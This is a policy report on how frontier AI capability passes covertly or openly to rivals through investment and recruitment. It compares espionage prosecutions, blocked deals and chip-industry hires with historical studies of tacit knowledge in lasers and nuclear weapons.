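# Covert acquisition of frontier AI capabilities through investment and researcher recruitment

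## What frontier AI capability is and how it can leave a laboratory

Frontier AI capability is the ability to build and run AI models at or near the best in the world. As of December 2026, only a few companies have it. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models available to the public, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek follow some months behind. A government or company that lacks the capability can develop it at home or obtain some of it from those who have it. This second route is often open, as when engineers read published papers, investors buy shares, or laboratories hire each other's staff. Acquisition becomes covert when the acquirer hides the recipient, the purpose or the transfer itself from the capability's holder or the holder's government.

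The practice is much older than AI. Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, trace China's programme for obtaining foreign technology to the years just after 1949. The programme first sought components for weapons and products, then the means of manufacturing those components, and then the basic science behind them. Computer intrusion came later. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, cites the Titan Rain attacks on American government and defence networks more than twenty years ago and the theft of intellectual property from technology companies in Operation Aurora in 2009. AI developers are vulnerable to similar theft because many are young companies with little experience of serious espionage, and they earn their money by giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

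### The parts of the capability and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developers made it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that the leading US developers keep their weights private, while Moonshot publishes its own so that other organisations can host and modify the models. But Amazon, also a US company, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

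Training methods are the algorithms and recipes that turn data and computing power into a model. Researchers in China and the United States publish many of these methods, but whatever a company leaves out of its papers stays within the company. Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, reports that China-affiliated researchers have produced more highly cited AI papers than US-affiliated researchers since 2016, although US-affiliated researchers still led in machine learning and language processing, the two subfields closest to today's frontier models.

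Engineering know-how is the skill of making all this work, such as keeping a training run going across thousands of chips or telling a promising experiment from a dead end. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, so it stays with them wherever they work. Many of them work in American laboratories. The writer Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that these laboratories employ many researchers from China, who come for the salaries, the colleagues and the computing power.

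Chips and computing systems are the part of frontier AI capability that outsiders can measure best, and the most unevenly distributed. According to the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Estimates of the overall American advantage range from seven to one (Wang) to nine to one (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

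In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling units to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chips to US export controls. Spending also contributes to the gap. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

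Shares of data are harder to estimate because each developer gathers its own text, code, images and records of human work, and seldom publishes what it has. The answers of strong models, which are good data for training weaker ones, do have clear owners. The companies that run the strongest models are American.

### The distance between the best American and Chinese models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the leading Chinese model was 93 days behind the American frontier on 3 December 2026. The calculation uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights, first scored at least as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so at the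 start of September. By December, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was only 52 days. Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is a valid comparison of countries only if no Chinese company has a stronger closed model. The measure also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, and including them could make the lag longer or shorter.

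Other measurements mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In a British and American study of cyberattack ability in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which predates GLM-5.3, scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (reported in Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

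The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones, likely in part because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Three months is therefore best read as the low end of a range. Wang estimates six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that tighter American restrictions could push the gap to nine months.

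### The routes out

Capability can leave a laboratory, or the country around it, in at least seven ways.

| Route | How it works | What mainly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers describe a method in a paper or a talk, and anyone may use it. | Methods |
| Open weights | A developer puts a finished model online for others to download. | Weights |
| Distillation | A developer trains its own model on the outputs of another in order to copy some of its abilities. | Training data |
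| Hacking | Intruders break into a company's network and copy its files. | Weights, code, documents |
| Chip smuggling | Middlemen deliver export-controlled chips to buyers whom the law bars from having them. | Chips |
| Investment | A foreign investor buys a firm, or a stake that brings access to its information or a say in its decisions. | Methods, data, plans |
| Recruitment | A company or government hires, or secretly pays, the people who built the technology. | Know-how, sometimes files |

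Distillation has drawn the most attention in 2026. Lohn told the commission that all three leading US developers have accused Chinese developers of it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April of industrial-scale campaigns run mainly from China. Kratsios added that the copiers do not reproduce the full capability of the American models but sell something similar for less. It is unsettled whether distillation breaks US law, and Lohn could not say with confidence that the statutes on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover it.

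Lohn puts chip smuggling into China at billions of dollars. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside the country. This lets them use the chips without bringing them into China.

Most covert routes leave evidence. Distillation takes a large number of queries, which pass through the victim's own servers. An intruder may leave traces in a network, and a smuggled chip has to be bought, shipped and installed. Investment and recruitment are harder to detect because people change jobs and funds take minority stakes every day, and outsiders cannot observe the purpose or source of funding that makes one of these events a covert transfer. The information may be passed on in conversation or carried in someone's memory.

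Hannas and Chang judged in 2019 that the main practices behind AI-related transfer to China were not illegal, and that many transfers, possibly most, were unmonitored and unknown outside China. They list company acquisitions and state-backed venture funds among the legal channels. They call recruiting websites and incentive schemes "extralegal", meaning that nobody can tell whether a given deal is lawful because outsiders do not normally examine such dealings. Some recruited scientists keep a post abroad and send information to China, under what Chinese programmes call a "two bases" arrangement.

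China's general policy is public. Its national AI plan of July 2017 urged companies to pursue mergers, equity stakes and venture investments overseas, and called for "special channels and policies" to recruit leading AI researchers. Hannas and Chang could follow directives like this one from the State Council down through ministries to recruitment calls and the minutes of associations abroad. But they could not normally use open sources to trace the collection of a particular technology for a particular project back to the office that had asked for it. An investigator may therefore know that Beijing encourages such deals but be unable to show that it was behind a particular one.

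### Why chips and biotechnology serve for comparison

Few documented cases of covert acquisition concern AI models. The same collectors have also pursued semiconductors and biotechnology, which have a longer record of prosecutions and blocked investments. Daniels describes a monthly bulletin in which more than 140 Chinese science diplomats list foreign technologies that might benefit China and how willing the owners seem to cooperate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed the issues from 2015 to 2020 and found 642 projects in 37 countries, nearly half of them in biotechnology or AI. The diplomats also recommended where Chinese investors should buy stakes.

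The fields also resemble AI in that documents alone are rarely enough. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs. Keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads, so anyone who wants that experience needs access to the engineers.

The comparison is limited by two differences. First, model weights are a finished product in a file, whereas a chip design is useless without a factory and a drug candidate without years of trials. A thief who copies the weights can use them as soon as enough computers are available, and needs the original engineers only to build the next model. Cases from the chip industry may therefore make AI theft look more dependent on people than it is. Second, a manufacturing process or a medicine can keep its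 value for many years, but rivals match a leading AI model within months. What an engineer takes from an AI laboratory may be common knowledge within a year, so a single departure does less damage than one from a chip plant, though a steady stream of departures may do more.

### The argument for tighter controls

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, holds that the United States and its allies are well ahead and that their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Applied to investment and recruitment, the case for tighter controls needs four premises:

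1. A person can carry away an important part of the capability, or an investor can reach it through a stake.
2. Rivals obtain it covertly in this way often enough to matter.
3. Investment screening, prosecution and research rules reduce the flow.
4. The loss that these measures prevent is greater than their cost.

The argument depends on all four claims. Someone may accept that a senior engineer knows things worth millions and still doubt that many such engineers secretly work for a foreign government.

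The second premise is the hardest to test, since a successful covert transfer leaves no record. Known cases set a minimum, and they over-represent the people who got caught. Motive is also an unreliable guide to how often transfers happen. Lohn considers China's incentives to steal American AI mixed, because its developers compete more on price and reach than on being first, and its government keeps American models out and has discouraged purchases of American chips. Lohn also thinks the incentives are growing, now that the best models help in cyberattacks and some are closed to the general public.

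The third premise can fail even if every measure works as intended, because a buyer who cannot invest may use distillation or hire the staff instead. A measure can also backfire. Lohn observes that American policies that repelled foreign researchers helped China's recruitment drive.

As for the fourth, the size of the gap limits the value of protection. If a rival would have matched a technique within three to nine months anyway, secrecy gains the leader at most those months, and their value depends on how the leader uses them. Protection also prevents some collaborations and deters some researchers from coming. Lohn takes covert transfer seriously, as do Hannas and Chang, yet all three recommend that the United States bring in more foreign AI talent, so a rule that keeps such people away has a drawback even in their view.

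## Covert, undisclosed and open acquisition

Whether an acquisition is covert depends on what the acquirer hides and from whom. An intelligence officer who poses as a university official hides who will receive the technology. An investor who claims to want a financial return but actually wants the firm's designs hides the purpose. An employee who secretly copies files hides the transfer. A founder who secretly sells his own firm's technology to a foreign ministry deceives his government but not his firm.

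Silence alone does not make an acquisition covert, since companies seldom announce ordinary hires and small investors rarely have to explain their plans. But a company that pays a new engineer through a shell firm, so that the previous employer will not find out, is hiding who receives the engineer's work. Staying silent also counts as hiding when a person knows that a rule or contract requires disclosure.

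### Four classes

Covertness is separate from legality. Acquisitions fall into four classes according to how they stand with the law and with disclosure rules.

| Class | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open and lawful | The parties make no secret of the transfer, and no law forbids it. | A company publicly hires a rival's researcher. |
| Lawful but undisclosed | Outsiders do not know of the transfer, and no rule requires anyone to tell them. | A foreign investor takes a small stake through a fund that does not name its backers. |
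| In breach of a contract or disclosure rule | Someone breaks a promise to an employer or leaves out a fact that a rule asks for, without committing a crime. | An engineer gives a paid talk without the employer's permission. |
| Criminal | Someone breaks a criminal law. | An employee steals trade secrets for a foreign government. |

The last class includes Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Academics who fail to report foreign posts are harder to classify, because the omission can be a matter for the university, or a crime if it amounts to a deliberate false statement to a federal agency.

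A change in the law can move a transfer from one class to another even when the conduct stays the same. American engineers had been working openly for Chinese chipmakers when, in October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Engineers who carried on without one risked prosecution, although their work was no more secret than before.

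### Yanjun Xu and the invitation to Nanjing

Yanjun Xu was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence agency. According to US prosecutors, he had targeted aviation companies since 2013. His best-documented target was an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio. The company made composite jet-engine fans that its rivals had not managed to copy.

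In March 2017 an official of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics contacted the engineer through LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. The engineer went in June without telling GE about the talk, and used some of the company's training material to prepare it. In Nanjing he met Xu, who gave a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. The hosts covered the engineer's travel and paid him $3,500. Up to this point he had broken his employer's rules, but he had no obvious reason to think he was dealing with a spy.

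The FBI found out about the trip and approached GE and the engineer, who agreed to cooperate. In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for system specifications and details of the design process. With GE's approval, the engineer sent a two-page document that carried a warning about proprietary information. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and received one that GE had vetted. The two arranged to meet in Europe, where Xu hoped to copy files from the laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October.

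A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China.

Xu's approach meets every part of the definition. He hid the recipient and the purpose from the engineer, and he meant to hide the transfer from GE. But once the engineer began to cooperate, Xu received only what GE and the FBI chose to send him, so the operation probably did GE little damage. His other operations may have done more damage. Prosecutors also presented evidence of a plot to plant malware on the computer of an employee at a French engine maker.

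The invitation worked because it looked routine. AI researchers regularly give talks at foreign universities, and their hosts often pay for the flight. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former federal employees that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were making similar approaches online by posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. That November MI5, Britain's domestic security service, alerted members of Parliament to two LinkedIn profiles of supposed recruiters that it said Chinese intelligence was using to make contact. An offer of paid work is therefore weak evidence of espionage. A better warning sign is a client who moves from asking for published knowledge to asking for internal documents, as happened when Xu asked for design details.

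### An open hire from OpenAI

The Chinese internet company Tencent announced in December 2025 that Yao Shunyu was its chief AI scientist. Yao had previously been a researcher at OpenAI, working on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Before that, at Princeton, he had helped develop ReAct, a published method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. At Tencent he reports to the president and runs the language model and AI infrastructure departments.

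Tencent was not entirely open about the move at first, dismissing it as a rumour when Bloomberg reported it in September 2025 along with talk of a very large pay package. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet about a senior hire, and a few months of public denial do not make one covert. The test is whether Tencent deceived OpenAI or the US government about where Yao was going or why, and there is no public sign that it did.

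Yao's move is lawful in both countries, provided he keeps OpenAI's secrets. The US government may still dislike it. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Tencent disputes the label, and the listing does not stop a researcher from taking a job there.

The hire also shows why covertness is a poor measure of damage. Xu went to great lengths to get a few files about one product, while Tencent got someone who had worked inside a leading laboratory and could direct whole teams by offering him a job. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of what Yao knows was unpublished or how long it will stay useful, but the potential transfer of skill is plainly larger than anything Xu obtained from GE.

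### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can do tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing and released Manus in March 2025. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal fell under American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. That summer, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China.

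Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. It said no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country during the review. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law.

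Beijing tightened its control of capital at about the same time. Bloomberg reported in April that Chinese agencies had told several technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government approved it. Limits on travel began earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress.

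Meta's purchase does not meet the definition of covert acquisition, because the buyer, the seller and the purpose were public. The planning commission's notice gave no detailed reasons, so the case against the deal has to be inferred from the earlier reviews and the circumstances. Engineers in China had built much of the product, and the sale would have put them and their methods to work for an American competitor. Manus relied on language models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude, so the main loss to China would have been a team that knew how to turn such models into a useful agent. And if a Chinese start-up could move to Singapore and sell itself to an American company within months, others would have an incentive to do the same.

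Beijing therefore based its decision on where the technology came from, even though the company had moved abroad. The United States saw the same deal as an ordinary purchase by an American company and a welcome gain of talent. But when Benchmark invested, Washington worried that American money would strengthen a Chinese AI company. Each government treated an open transaction as a possible threat when it expected the other side to benefit.

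The exit bans go further than an ordinary investment review. A government that blocks a sale can stop the transfer of shares, code and contracts, but the founders can still resign and join the buyer. Keeping them in the country prevents this but severely restricts their freedom. It may also give other founders a reason to leave China before their companies attract attention.

### The Nvidia affair

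The most prominent spying allegation of 2026 concerns Alice Huang, a Chinese national and former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips. On 29 October the New York Times reported that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), and that she had been "found to be passing intelligence" to China. In November, Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* stated that US intelligence officials had concluded that she was an asset of the MSS, meaning someone who secretly helps an intelligence service but isn't employed by it.

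Later reports do not support so firm a conclusion. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story based on five anonymous sources, reports that officials agree on the underlying facts but disagree about what they mean. The FBI has assessed that the intelligence does not show that she is a Chinese intelligence officer or asset. The CIA believes the reporting does not clearly show her holding sensitive national security information or passing it to China, though new evidence may emerge. A classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly indicated that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset.

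Much less has been said on the record than by anonymous sources. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has said on television that there are FBI investigations involving Alice Huang and that US agencies intercepted communications involving her. Prosecutors have not charged her with any crime, according to *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation "groundless" and a smear, according to *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (Xinhua, 2026).

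Almost everything reported about Alice Huang's dealings with the MSS comes from unnamed officials. *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (The Straits Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that she was in touch with an MSS officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises press accounts of a classified briefing for congressional staff on 24 November. The briefers reportedly did not dispute that she had gathered information for China, but they had no evidence that the MSS had directed her to begin the affair. Officials also reportedly did not believe that she had passed on any significant intelligence. Unnamed officials reportedly considered her business partner, Kang Wei, a more important figure and described him as a Chinese intelligence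 asset.

NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November and said that it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. The board said this at the start of the inquiry, so it carries less weight than a finding would. Jensen Huang resigned a few days later. On 23 November the board reinstated him by a unanimous vote, saying that his return posed no national security risk, based on input from senior US officials. The investigation continues. Davis (2026) reports in *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big* that Jensen Huang has since denied to Congress that he gave Alice Huang sensitive information about NVIDIA or its chips, though he admitted leaving her alone with his phone and laptop.

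People hide affairs for private reasons, so a secret affair is not in itself a covert acquisition. If Alice Huang sought Nvidia's secrets for the MSS, the case would meet the definition and would probably be criminal. If she only talked to an official of her own government about her work, her conduct might have been lawful but undisclosed. The Justice Department is reportedly examining two laws whose application depends on this difference, the Foreign Agents Registration Act and Section 951. Stanciuc describes Section 951 as a ban on acting in the United States as a foreign government's agent without telling the authorities.

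Her nationality cannot settle the matter. On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe answered a question about her links to the MSS by saying that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, objects that this remark confirmed nothing about her in particular. China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to assist intelligence work but sets no specific penalty for failing to. It allows up to fifteen days' detention for obstructing intelligence officers, and it is unclear whether a simple refusal would count. Clarke adds that this gap hardly matters in practice, because the Chinese state can put pressure on people whatever the statute says. But a state's power to demand help from anyone is not evidence that a given person has provided it; if it were, every open hire of a Chinese researcher would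 count as covert.

Many officials regard the diversion of chips as a greater threat to national security than the affair, according to AsiaOne. Some of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips went to data centres in South-east Asia that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and US officials suspect that others were smuggled into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

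## What a departing researcher can carry

Advocates of tighter controls assume that one researcher can take an important part of a laboratory's capability to their next job. Whether that is true depends on the form of the knowledge.

Some of what a departing researcher can carry is in files, such as source code, design documents, the settings of a training run or the weights. A person can copy a file without understanding it. But copying often leaves a record in the company's logs, and it can make an ordinary job change a crime, as it did for Linwei Ding, who took documents about Google's AI chips and data centres. Software for running a data centre stays useful longer than stolen weights, provided the recipient has similar hardware.

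Other knowledge can be passed on in a sentence, without copying anything, even if it was expensive to discover. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was building a public collection of training text from more than 90 snapshots of the web. Its researchers expected that removing pages repeated across snapshots would produce better models. It barely helped, and removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better. The researchers had to train a series of test models to learn this, but anyone who hears the result can use it the same day. The advantage disappears as soon as a rival publishes the idea or discovers it independently.

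Tacit knowledge is the slowest to transfer because newcomers learn it by working alongside someone who has it. It also tends to stay useful longest, since an engineer's sense of which results to distrust does not depend on any one model. It becomes less useful when the hardware or methods change, and parts of it stop being tacit when someone writes them down.

### Copying a laser

The classic evidence on tacit knowledge comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. Someone who had already built one could build another of the simplest type in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by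 then considerable. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff. Collins traced twelve such links between laboratories, and four involved people moving for a long period.

Collins gives an example of what the documents left out in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a wire joining a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not where the capacitor sits. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, which would make the wire too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

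Even visits sometimes failed, because the successful laboratories did not know which features mattered. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve its source had specified. An American laboratory used aluminium banister rail for its electrodes, and it worked perfectly.

Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. Several told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, because they were competing for the same grants and discoveries. His study therefore shows how little the published papers conveyed, but not how much of the rest was impossible to write down. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

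The delay can be much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western physicists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals until 1999, about 20 years later. It attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge.

### Copying a bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments wanted them badly and spent enormous sums on them. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compares the histories of the countries that had built a bomb.

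*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Even with these documents and Stalin's full support, Soviet designers needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of that time went into producing plutonium, but the designers also had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and they had great trouble casting the explosives that compress the bomb's core.

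Britain also had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb with a technical staff of about 3,000. They helped write a manual from memory. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles for casting molten plutonium. Britain took five years to copy the bomb, though MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it had fewer resources and that other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Even so, this is the closest historical parallel to hiring away a research team, and it suggests that each member mainly knows one part of the work.

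The American designers the two sociologists interviewed said a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to put the knowledge into a secret textbook and given up. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress the value of experience, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that experience was important.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge limits to their argument. Knowing that something is possible encourages others to try and helps them decide where to concentrate. They can draw on useful skills from neighbouring industries and buy equipment that the pioneers had to invent. Iraq bought much of what it needed for its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, but a lack of skilled staff still held the programme back.

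### Why software may be different

The main objection to applying these studies to AI is that lasers and bombs are physical objects, and no drawing records everything about them. A program is a complete set of instructions to a computer, so a copy on the same hardware does the same thing. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that copying a program is much easier than writing it. An AI researcher can also run many small experiments in a week, whereas a bomb designer might wait years for a test.

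This objection is right about finished models. It is weaker for building the next one, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and a laboratory can afford only a few very large runs. Somebody has to judge which results will still apply at the larger scale. The weapons designers had a similar problem, since their computer programs only approximated a real explosion.

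AI may also be reducing how much of the work stays tacit. Lohn warned the US commission that companies are putting their staff's experience into digital form so that AI agents can use it. A rival who once had to hire an engineer for that experience could then steal some of it by hacking. If he is right, rivals will depend less on hiring, and computer security will matter more.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

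Liang Mong-song's move from TSMC to Samsung is probably the best-known case of a chip expert changing employers. He helped develop manufacturing processes at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, from 1992 to 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, arguing among other things that he had begun helping Samsung while still teaching. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling for TSMC in 2015 and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

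By then Samsung was already mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Samsung had begun production in early 2015, some months before TSMC began mass production with its comparable 16-nanometre process, and had won part of the order for Apple's next iPhone processor.

In October 2017 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, named Liang co-chief executive. Its most advanced chips were then 28-nanometre. SMIC started 14-nanometre production in late 2019, and in 2022 analysts found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a flagship phone, although SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its newest chips. Liang wrote in a leaked letter of December 2020 that his team had done in three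 years what usually takes a decade.

Samsung and SMIC both advanced quickly after hiring Liang, but both were already trying to catch up. Samsung was one of the world's largest chipmakers, spent billions on new factories and had developed earlier processes in an alliance with IBM. SMIC had started a joint 14-nanometre project with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research institute Imec in 2015, two years before Liang arrived. It also had state money, and Liang mentions in his letter a team of more than 2,000 engineers. Companies tend to hire someone like Liang just when they are about to invest heavily, so some of the progress would have happened without him.

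Still, he probably did make a difference at two such different firms. Most likely, he saved them time by knowing which steps to attempt and in what order, which was possible because they had the factories and engineers to carry them out. He could not make up for everything SMIC lacked, and TSMC had moved on to 3 nanometres by the end of 2022.

### What one AI engineer could take

A senior engineer who leaves an American AI laboratory for a foreign rival without copying any files will still remember the main features of the training recipe: how large to make the parts of the model, how to mix the data, and in what order to train on it.

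Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what such knowledge is worth. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then split the differences between models into four parts: computing power, progress common to the whole field, the developer's own advantage, and whatever was peculiar to each model. The equation is

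score = constant + 0.789 × log(computing power) + period effect + company effect + remainder

where the score is on a logarithmic scale. Dividing a company effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result shows how many times more computing power a small developer would need to do equally well. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of about 60, and DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives 2.3.

Company advantages mattered most for small, cheap models. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and the power used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. These figures suggest that a laboratory with the know-how but few chips could build an efficient model but would struggle to build the best one. For a company short of chips, though, know-how that halves the computing power it needs is worth as much as doubling its supply. Chinese developers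 are in that position, so American know-how may be worth more to them than to an American rival.

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the laboratories that matter most here, are so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero, partly because outsiders had to guess how much computing power the companies used. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field. A company's advantage also includes things that nobody can carry in their head, such as training data. Microsoft's small models, for example, learned largely from text that other AI models had written.

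Knowledge of failed experiments may be as valuable as the recipe. Laboratories rarely publish their failures, although DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model described two approaches that failed. An engineer who remembers fifty failed experiments can save a new employer months of computing. But this knowledge can also mislead, because an idea that failed on last year's models may work on larger ones.

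The distinction between what an engineer can take and what stays behind is clearer for data. The engineer can explain which filters to use and which sources proved worthless, but the cleaned text, licensed archives and examples written by paid experts remain with the former employer. The new employer has to collect its own data or produce substitutes with another model.

Running a large cluster is the most tacit of these skills. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Engineers who have been through this know how to find a faulty chip and restart quickly. Some of that skill depends on the equipment, so someone used to Nvidia's chips would have a lot to relearn on Huawei's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a training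 run on Huawei's chips even with Huawei engineers in its offices.

The recipient must supply the rest. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, including money, several kinds of specialist, processing plants and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. An AI developer likewise needs chips, electricity, data and a team that can act on the newcomer's advice. Elon Musk's company xAI shows how fast a developer with all of these can progress. It started in 2023 with a dozen founders, many of them from Google and OpenAI, built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips and had a model close to the frontier by February 2025. A Chinese laboratory already has a capable team, so one more engineer would mostly bring it recent, unpublished results.

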